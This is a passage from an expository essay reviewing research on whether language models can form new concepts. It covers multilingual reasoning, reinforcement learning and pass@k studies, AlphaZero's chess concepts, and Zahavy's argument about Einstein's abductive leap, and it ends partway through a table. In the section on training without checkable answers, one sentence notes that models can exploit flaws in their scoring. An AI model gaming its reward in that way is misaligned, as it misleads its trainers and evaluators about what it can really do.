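A study of eleven languages makes it easier to separate the effect of how much text a language has from the effect of its structure. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model has an answer before it writes it down. They gave three sizes of a DeepSeek model 250 grade-school maths problems in each language and made them reason in that language. They cut the reasoning off at various points, including the beginning, and asked for an immediate answer.

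At each cut, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the fraction of those answers that the model had not yet written. If the model got 60% right and had already written the answer in a quarter of those cases, the result was 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The final score is the average of these results over all the cuts. The largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.52 in Spanish, 0.47 in Japanese, 0.46 in Thai, 0.45 in Chinese, and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. The gap between English and Swahili was wider for the smallest model, which scored 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili.

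Swahili and Telugu belong to unrelated families and have little in common except that models are trained on relatively little text in either. Japanese and Thai are also very different from English, yet the model did much better in them. The amount of training text therefore explains the pattern better than the structure of the language does, though not perfectly. The model scored lower in Chinese than in Japanese despite being trained on more Chinese text, partly because it tended to write the answer earlier in Chinese, which lowers the score.

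The correct answer also became more prominent from layer to layer in much the same way in every language. In languages with plenty of text, the hidden states stayed close to the English ones even on problems that the model got wrong. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model follows one route to the answer, centred on English. To test whether the model had memorized published answers, they changed one number in problems it had solved without written reasoning. It still gave the old answer roughly 30% of the time, so memorization plays some part. But this happened more often in Swahili than in English, so memorization is unlikely to explain why the model did better in English. On competition problems, no language scored above 0.06, because the models seldom had the answer before writing it.

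Language made almost no difference in a third kind of task. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mown. When asked whether Paul got the money, people nearly always say no, although this doesn't follow logically. Another item says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. John isn't hungry, but people still infer more than half the time that there is pizza.

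Many models applied one rule to both kinds of sentence. Some read every "if" as "only if", while others followed strict logic. Their average accuracy, counting the human reading as correct, ranged only from 63.9% in English to 65.2% in Catalan. Catalan has far less text than English, so the amount of text didn't matter much here. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a language's structure, because the four languages are related and build such sentences in similar ways. Some models also answered Catalan questions in Spanish or English, so they may not have been working in Catalan.

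### What speakers have written down

Models answer some questions better in other languages than in English, even though English has the most training text. For *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) gave four models 3,871 factual questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, both in the original language and in English translation. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 71.7% of the Chinese questions right in Chinese and 61.2% in English. For Korean questions the figures were 78.1% and 67.6%, and for Arabic ones 83.8% and 77.5%. Only two of the twelve comparisons favoured English, both of them on the Arabic questions.

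Korean makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, a widely used collection of web pages. Gemini still answered the questions about Korean subjects better in Korean than in English, presumably because Korean speakers have written more about those subjects. This suggests that the advantage comes from what people have recorded in a language, not from the total amount of text or the grammar. However, the translations weaken this evidence. Kang and Kim used Google's translation service, and a question about a Korean proverb may lose its best clue when translated into English.

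They also told the models which language to think in. With English questions, telling Gemini to think in Chinese and answer in English raised its score on the Chinese set from 61.2% to 64.4%, well short of the 71.7% it reached in Chinese. With Korean questions, telling it to think in English lowered its score. So a prompt can recover some of the missing knowledge, though these experiments can't show whether the models changed their internal processing as instructed.

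Moral judgements are a harder test of culture because they have no answer key. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, proposed that people who live with corrupt or unreliable institutions write differently about bribery and tax evasion, and that models pick up this difference. Powdthavee asked six models to rate how acceptable various acts were, in nine languages from Danish to Bengali. Both studies were preregistered, meaning that the predictions were publicly recorded before the data were collected.

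The first study described the institutional setting explicitly, such as an informal payment to an official for a permit. None of the predictions held up across more than 48,000 ratings. For the second study, Powdthavee added scenarios that left it unclear whether the institutions worked, and predicted that ratings would differ more between languages on these than on scenarios that named the failure. They did, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .086, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if there were no real effect).

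The more encouraging results are weaker evidence. The languages disagreed more about the unclear scenarios than about private matters such as deceiving a friend, but Powdthavee had planned that comparison only as a secondary one. Across all nine languages, disagreement between two languages did not reliably follow the difference between their countries' institutions (r = 0.16). It did when Powdthavee left out Chinese (r = 0.52), but Powdthavee chose to do so after looking at the data. Powdthavee suggests that safety training makes models give uniform answers whenever a prompt mentions corruption directly. Testing this would require comparing models before and after such training, which neither study did.

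Even a clear correlation would leave the cause uncertain. Countries with reliable institutions tend to be richer, and richer countries tend to put more text online per speaker. A ranking by institutions may therefore partly reflect the amount of training data.

### Switching languages to get more ideas

An experiment that compares one model in two languages cannot show that a thought is inexpressible for that model. If the model solves a maze in English, it has the concepts the maze requires, and failing in Icelandic shows only that it didn't use them. A model that has to work entirely in Icelandic may be able to express the solution to a 12 × 12 maze but unable to find it. A model that is free to translate the instructions first can find the solution but doesn't normally do so. To look for inexpressible thoughts, researchers would need separate models, each trained on only one language.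 Mukherjee and colleagues came closest to this, but they measured where concepts lie, not what the models could work out with them.

If habit is most of the problem, working in a different language could break it. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested this on 100 open-ended questions. They started a model's written reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" in one of 15 languages, which usually made it continue in that language, then had it give its final answer in English. They collected 15 answers to each question and used another model to group those with the same meaning. The table shows the number of different answers as a percentage of the total.

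| Model | Reasoning in English | Average of 14 other languages | Best single language | One answer from each language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 | 36.0 | 41.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 38.3 | 46.0 | 52.4 | 52.1 |

The smallest model gave about four different answers out of 15 when it reasoned in English and between six and seven when it used all the languages. Another model rated quality only one or two points out of 100 lower when the reasoning was in a language other than English. On a second set of questions, the gains were smaller, and for Qwen3-32B the average non-English language was hardly better than English.

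Languages whose hidden states were further from those of English gave more varied answers. Xu and Zhang relate this to the idea that languages organise concepts differently, but their figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a model's reasoning may be less settled in a language it is less proficient in. These models are proficient in Chinese and French but not in Occitan. Chinese gave less variety than most of the other languages, although its structure differs greatly from that of English, and Occitan gave more than its close relative French in all four models. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, has a similar effect. In one test, mixing languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much variety as English at a temperature of 2.

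Xu and Zhang also used multiple-choice questions about cultures and values, and scored the models by how widely their answers were spread. Mixing languages produced a wider spread than asking for novel answers in seven of eight comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin. But a model that picked its answers at random would score very well on this measure.

Changing the language a model reasons in is easy and seems to be a practical way to get a wider range of suggestions. It is less promising for problems that need long, exact reasoning, since models were worse at mazes in Icelandic and at maths in Swahili. A user could collect ideas in many languages and have the model check them in the one it knows best, but none of these experiments tested that. Xu and Zhang's method counts answers that differ from one another, even if people have already thought of them.

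## What reinforcement learning adds to concepts learned from text

Current language models learn both from text and from the scores that their attempts earn in reinforcement learning. A method can earn a high score even if it appears nowhere in the training text, so a model could in principle acquire a concept that none of the people who wrote that text had. Premise 1 of the supplied-concepts argument, that a model gets its concepts only from text, described early language models well but leaves out this second source. Reasoning in Occitan, by contrast, may make a model's answers more varied, but the model learned Occitan from text, as it did English.

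### Chess concepts from a self-taught program

In the extreme case, a system learns from scores alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and played against itself. Training made it more likely to choose moves its search ranked highly, and used the results of the games to correct its evaluations of positions.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

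Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar concepts. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, and prefers one to the rest. The researchers searched for a direction v in the network's internal numbers that satisfies

v · z<sup>+</sup><sub>t</sub> ≥ v · z<sup>−</sup><sub>t</sub>

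at every step t. Here z<sup>+</sup><sub>t</sub> is the network's list of numbers for the position after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z<sup>−</sup><sub>t</sub> is the list for a worse one. Such a direction represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases, as another plan might increase control of the centre. For things that a plan avoids, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that qualified, they chose one that used few of the numbers.

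They then checked whether each candidate was useful. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

To check for novelty, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could rebuild it more accurately than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%. In Heninger's terms, the remaining concepts lay closer to the span of AlphaZero's games than to the span of human games. But both sets of directions came from AlphaZero's network, so the test can't prove that no grandmaster had the concept.

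Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then set out to learn the concepts. Each attempted 12 or 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions without explanation, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
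| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. This apparently pointless detour helps White because the pawn move weakens Black's king so much that White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining the two in such a position was new.

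AlphaZero shows that a program can learn concepts without human text. It provides less evidence about premise 4, since its new concepts may be combinations of old ones. Unlike AlphaZero, language models also start with the habits of millions of writers.

### Attempt, check, reinforce

Suppose a language model is learning to solve maths problems with known answers. It writes eight solutions to the same problem, which differ because the program draws each token partly at random. A checker gives a solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (For computer code, the checker runs tests.) A common training algorithm then gives each attempt an *advantage*:

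A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) / σ

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average score, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right solutions get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, then moves on to another problem.

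In reinforcement learning, nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. The algorithm reinforces ways of thinking that lead to right answers, including unusual ones that no author has used.

If all eight attempts fail, however, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the loop can strengthen only what the model has already managed to do. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore give the model nothing to learn from.

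### What a thousand attempts reveal

Reinforcement learning may give a model new abilities or only make it use old ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing how models did on maths, programming and visual problems before and after such training. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

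Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models (the versions before that training) with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. During one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

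A model that tries often enough may get the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) instead counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and concludes that training does promote correct reasoning. Lucky guesses may inflate base models' scores in some tests, though Yue and colleagues found little sign of this in the solutions they read.

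Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model widened the range of problems it could solve, which its own trial and error had not done. This is what premise 1 would predict.

How much a success after many attempts tells us depends on how many attempts it took. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

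| Chance per attempt | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts | Average wait at one attempt a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 17 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 12 days |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 32,000 years |

Suppose a base model has a 0.1% chance of producing a certain solution, and training raises that to 50%. The solution becomes far more useful but is not new, since anyone could have found it by sampling the base model repeatedly. If training raised a chance of one in a trillion to 50%, the result would in practice be a discovery. The base model could already have produced either solution, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

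Reinforcement learning can help a model reach a solution it would almost never produce at first, by strengthening the individual steps. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time, the chance of getting them all right is 0.25<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a trillion. If practice on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 97%, the chance of getting the whole solution right rises to 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 54%.

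Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, make this argument with a five-step problem. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the chance of getting all five right rises from 0.3<sup>5</sup> = 0.0024 to 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.168. They treat the first figure as practically zero, but it gives a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so a longer chain of steps would support their argument better. They also trained models on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on these problems closely followed the product of the accuracies on the separate steps.

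In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. This often made the models better at those operations but did not reliably help them with sequences of operations. Training on whole sequences helped with both.

### Problems the base model never solved

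Other researchers have looked for gains on problems that a base model never solves, even after many attempts. One 2025 method, ProRL, continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL's reported gains on letter puzzles that its base model solved poorly. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL also kept expanding what its model could solve on some hard programming and unfamiliar tasks, but plateaued on others.

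Sun and colleagues wanted a task that no model could have read about. They adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes, and invented a programming language for it. Their base model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced no improvement because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Training with partial credit also stalled, but by then the model occasionally produced complete solutions. When the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose suddenly. The final model solved every puzzle in the test set.

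The model learned a procedure that it could not carry out before. It did not necessarily learn a concept that people lack, because the puzzles resemble standard exercises in designing simple automatic machines, and people wrote the tests that provided partial credit. Results were weakest when a problem called for an unconventional approach. For example, in a separate task about simulating bouncing balls, models trained on ordinary cases did poorly when the starting conditions made the motion repeat exactly.

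Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain why experiments on this question disagree. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what each model had read. Reinforcement learning never increased the share of these problems that a model could solve in 128 attempts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could only occasionally solve, raised that share on harder problems by up to 42%. Training on problems that were much too hard did not produce these gains.

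The pretraining text still mattered. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to problems with the same arithmetic but a different kind of story if simple problems with that kind of story made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not if they made up 0.1% or less.

Cai and colleagues found that larger models also needed a starting point. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. When the researchers first trained the models on a few worked solutions that a teacher model had written for problems near the limit of the models' ability, the share rose by 9.8 points over the base models, though the missing ideas came from the teacher's text.

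*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a new way of thinking can emerge. The researchers taught versions of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or both. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that knew both methods reached at least 95% accuracy because they had learned which method suited which problem. Models that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and those that knew only the backward method at about 50%. None invented the method it lacked, even though working backward would have been only a modest discovery.

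### The dispute in 2026

The broadest recent comparison supports Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yang compared 20 released models, including a version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Yang divided each gain in first-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing before the token limit, getting finished answers right more often, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, the last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of maths and physics problems.

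Eight failures are weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, so this count probably overstates what reinforcement learning adds. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% held up under further sampling or reading. However, many books and web pages cover maths and physics, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that new abilities are least likely to appear in areas that pretraining has already covered.

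Results differ when a model can act, see what happens and try something else. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained models stayed ahead of their base models on four benchmarks of this kind as the number of attempts grew. The trained models did not generally choose better single actions. In identical situations, one trained model chose a better action than its base model only 46.8% of the time in a programming task and 42.8% of the time in a game about crossing a frozen lake. Right after a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

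The base model assigned the trained model's single actions nearly the same probability as its own. But the trained model's complete successful runs were typically about 10<sup>99</sup> times as likely under the trained model as under the base model. This fits the calculation with 20 steps, in which each step is plausible but the whole sequence is not. The ratio exaggerates the difference in behavior, though, because it is based on the exact wording of each run, and the base model might do the same things in other words.

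Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on grade-school arithmetic. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but its internal representation of arithmetic mistakes hardly changed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. The paper suggests that training created them, but the model may already have had them and only later begun to use them for reasoning. The four features that the paper examines closely also have meanings that people can readily describe.

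The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to. Reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and it can extend them to problems the base model would almost never solve, as long as training leads up to them in small enough steps. Nearly all the evidence comes from models much smaller than today's best, and none of these experiments tested for concepts that people lack.

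### When nobody can mark the answer

Premise 1 is therefore false as a general claim about current models. A model that learns from test results gets information from the tests as well as from human-written text. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from the results of games against itself. Mathematics is especially suitable for this kind of training because a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

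*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this form of training as limited to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites evidence that reasoning learned this way helps much less with general questions than with checkable problems. It also warns that the more the scores depend on the model itself, the more the gains depend on what the base model could already do and on scoring flaws the model can exploit.

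Developers can ask people or another language model to score an essay or a theory, but the standards then come from human judgement or from text, so the scores bring human concepts back into training. This is another example of the verifier gap. A checker in 1904 could have confirmed that Einstein's algebra was correct, but rewarding him for giving up absolute simultaneity would have required a further standard.

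## The argument that text alone cannot supply new premises

Checking Einstein's algebra also doesn't explain where his premises came from. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a language model could do the algebra but could never have found the premises. His example is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein finished ten years after the paper on simultaneity.

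The title refers to a diagram that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. As *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) explains, the diagram has experience at the bottom and a theory's axioms (its basic premises) above it. Einstein held that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms, and that scientists reach the axioms by an intuitive jump. They then deduce consequences from the axioms and compare these with experience.

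### Deduction, induction and abduction

Zahavy identifies the jump with *abduction*, one of three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. In *deduction*, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A tenant who knows that the stairwell smells of bread whenever the bakery downstairs is baking, and that the ovens are on, can deduce that the stairwell smells of bread. *Induction* infers a general rule from particular cases, as when a new tenant notices the smell on twenty mornings when the ovens are on and concludes that baking always causes it. *Abduction* starts from a surprising observation and infers something that would explain it. If the stairwell smells of bread on a Sunday, when the bakery should be closed, the tenant may infer that someone is baking there. This explanation could be wrong, because the smell could also come from a neighbour's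 bread machine.

The tenant explains the surprise with a rule they already know. Peirce's term "abduction" also covers inventing a new rule, which is the kind Zahavy's argument needs. Models already propose explanations that use known rules, and laboratory experiments have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses generated by Google's Co-Scientist, according to *The Socratic PAUSE*.

### Einstein's route to general relativity

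The 1905 theory of special relativity covered only observers in steady motion and left out gravity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance. But if observers disagree about which events are simultaneous, they also disagree about what "instantly" means.

In 1907, the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein for a review article on relativity. Einstein first tried to fit gravity into special relativity, but the attempt conflicted with Galileo's law that all bodies fall equally fast, according to Weinstein (2012), in *Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907*. In Newton's physics, that law depends on a coincidence. A falling body obeys

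m<sub>i</sub>a = m<sub>g</sub>g,

where a is its acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. The inertial mass m<sub>i</sub> measures how hard the body is to accelerate, and the gravitational mass m<sub>g</sub> measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. All bodies fall equally fast only if the two masses are always in the same proportion. Nothing in Newton's theory requires this, but experiments had confirmed it to about one part in a billion.

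Einstein then realized that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, and that anything they let go of stays beside them. He later called this the happiest thought of his life. He also imagined the reverse, a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, which is known as the *equivalence principle*.

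It has consequences that nobody had observed. Suppose a light ray crosses an elevator 3 metres wide that accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second, the rate at which things fall on Earth. The crossing takes ten billionths of a second, and in that time the acceleration lifts the floor by an extra

½ × 9.8 × (10<sup>−8</sup>)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> metres,

so to the physicist the ray bends down by that amount. If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, it must bend light too. The bend is less than the width of a proton, so no physicist was going to come across it by accident.

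By 1912, Einstein had realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, and he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. Within months they came close to the final equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed these did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein published the correct equations in November 1915, a week after announcing that his theory explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

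### From Einstein to language models

Zahavy's argument has five premises:

1. General relativity rests on new axioms, such as the equivalence principle.
2. Induction could not have supplied them, because almost no data conflicted with Newton's theory.
3. Deduction could not have supplied them, because it needs axioms to start from.
4. Einstein found them by abduction, using imagined physical experience.
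5. Language models can do induction and increasingly deduction, but have no physical experience to draw on.

He concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

His second premise relies on how accurate the predictions of Newton's theory were. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce.

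As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a *world model*, a system that learns to simulate an environment. He thinks a program that only generates videos will show an apple falling because apples usually fall in videos. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, an AI would have to act inside the simulation, for instance by cutting the elevator's cable, and see what happens. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences and expects mathematics to need a different kind of simulation.

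The equivalence principle can be stated in the vocabulary of 1907, since it uses only gravity, acceleration and the idea that two situations look the same from inside. Zahavy's argument is therefore about whether a model could come up with such an idea.

### Clues in print

The inference in premise 2 from a lack of anomalous data to a lack of clues is too quick. Anyone who compared Newton's theory with special relativity could see that they conflicted, because gravity acts instantly in Newton's theory. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was also well known. *What was Einstein's Principle of Equivalence?* (Norton, 1985) describes how Einstein came to see this unexplained coincidence as the key to extending relativity. Neither clue was an error in Newton's predictions, so a system that only fits measurements would miss both, but a language model is also trained on what physicists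 wrote about their theories.

Zahavy largely accepts this. He thinks an AI could find conflicts between theories much as it finds bugs in software, and he describes modelling a theory of gravity on Maxwell's theory of electricity as a form of deduction. He also considers the objection that Einstein was looking for a simpler theory, one that needs a single kind of mass where Newton's needs two. He answers that the simplicity often appears only at the end. Einstein's 1913 draft replaced Newton's single equation with ten complicated ones, and a system that preferred short descriptions might have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan instead. The same problem arises with a new unit that takes 40 bits to define, which saves no space overall until a learner has met enough tasks that use it.

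Premise 3 is true of any fixed set of axioms, but an axiom of one theory can be a consequence of another. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe a reply to Zahavy in which Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as a force carried by a massless particle. This route was not available in 1907, because quantum field theory did not exist, and someone had to find its premises first too. But it does show that general relativity can be reached without Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

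The mathematics Einstein needed was also already available. Bernhard Riemann had developed the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century, and Grossmann recognised that Einstein could use it. Zahavy compares the two years of work after 1913 to a search that current AI could carry out. He thinks a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and might have caught the error that delayed Einstein and Grossmann.

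### Whether the jump needs a body

This leaves premises 4 and 5. Einstein's thought experiment can be written down, and a few lines of algebra contain much of it. A body falls with acceleration (m<sub>g</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>)g. Relative to someone who falls with acceleration g, its acceleration is

(m<sub>g</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>)g − g,

which is zero if the two masses are equal. A system that has never felt anything can work this out from Newton's laws.

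Zahavy could answer that a thought may be hard to find by writing, even if it is easy to write down afterwards. He quotes Einstein's remark that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. The remark is good evidence about how Einstein worked, but it doesn't show that other methods would fail.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that a good representation can play the role Zahavy assigns to physical experience. Scientific diagrams, for instance, show some relations that are hard to see in equations. Farmer describes a model that received a figure from a theory of gravitational waves, proposed that its central mathematical structure was equivalent to one astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer uses this single case to show that abduction without a body is possible, and makes no claim about how often models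 manage it. The abduction was also modest, since both structures were already known. Farmer grants that people with bodies created the diagrams, but a system can use them without having one.

Balani and Panda offer a case from 1900. Max Planck explained the light that hot objects give off by assuming that they exchange energy only in fixed amounts,

E = hν,

where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a new constant. He got there by counting the ways to divide energy among oscillators, and no imagined sensation played a part. Planck did have measured spectra to explain, so his case is better evidence against premise 4 than against the importance of data.

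Balani and Panda still agree with Zahavy's conclusion, but for a different reason. They think a system gives up a basic rule only when its errors have physical consequences for it, and that errors have no such consequences for a model whose weights no longer change. But a model can reject an assumption in its written reasoning without any change to its weights, and its errors do change the weights during training.

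More generally, "abduction" names a result without explaining how a thinker reaches it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) calls Zahavy's scheme "a starting point, not a foundation", because none of its three inferences alone explains where new mathematical content comes from. The fact that a model learned by predicting text doesn't establish which inferences it can make. Zahavy himself says that models are getting better at deduction, which they also learned through training.

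### Deciding what to give up

Even if the clues, the mathematics and the thought experiment were all available in words, a defender of Zahavy could still say that somebody had to judge which assumption to give up. A conflict between theories shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. As Zahavy puts it, "identifying the error is distinct from generating the fix".

Two cases from astronomy show how hard the judgement is. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law and assumed that an unseen planet was responsible, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They assumed the same about Mercury's anomaly, but this time the law was wrong. Kuhn's two students of mechanics show that how people learn a theory can also affect which of its laws they are willing to question.

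Einstein had to make such judgements for eight years. Norton writes in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that the equivalence principle served Einstein well until it led to a theory that violated the conservation of momentum. Einstein then turned the conservation of energy and momentum into a procedure that he used repeatedly. Norton also thinks the equivalence principle is a doubtful logical foundation for the finished theory. If so, the 1907 thought was more of a guide than an axiom, and the picture of one jump followed by deduction is too simple. It is easier to imagine a machine carrying out a series of smaller steps, with checks along the way. But the checks didn't determine Einstein's choices. Norton recounts in *Einstein's Methods* that Einstein tried one approach based on physical reasoning and another based on mathematical naturalness in his private notebook, and could not get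 them to agree.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests part of this ability by giving fourteen models puzzles in which the obvious answer breaks a rule. In the smallest puzzle, a hidden set of objects lies between an input and an output. An operation acts on the hidden objects, and doing it twice must put everything back. The simplest solution would be a single object that the operation leaves alone, but the puzzle also requires the operation to change something and allows at most three objects. The object connected to the input has to stay where it is, so the model must invent two more for the operation to swap.

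Without the extra rules, three leading models gave the simplest solution in 106 of 108 attempts. With the rules, they found the correct new solution in 159 of 162. Two older models that answered without written reasoning broke a rule in almost every attempt. So the best models can drop a default solution and build one that was not in the data, although the puzzle specifies what to drop and what form the answer should take. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Einstein's leap also raises the question of how a model could propose the rules itself, which they did not test.

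### A model trained on orbits

Zahavy also cites an experiment in which a model learned to predict the motion of planets without learning the law of gravity that governs it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions, and Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

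They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals as tokens. They then trained a network with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. It predicted well even for solar systems it had not seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay put.

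The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the test on about 10,000 simulated systems, this time using the size of the force. To find out what law the predictions followed, they took five samples of them and had a program search for the formula that best fitted each. In the table, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

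| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup> |
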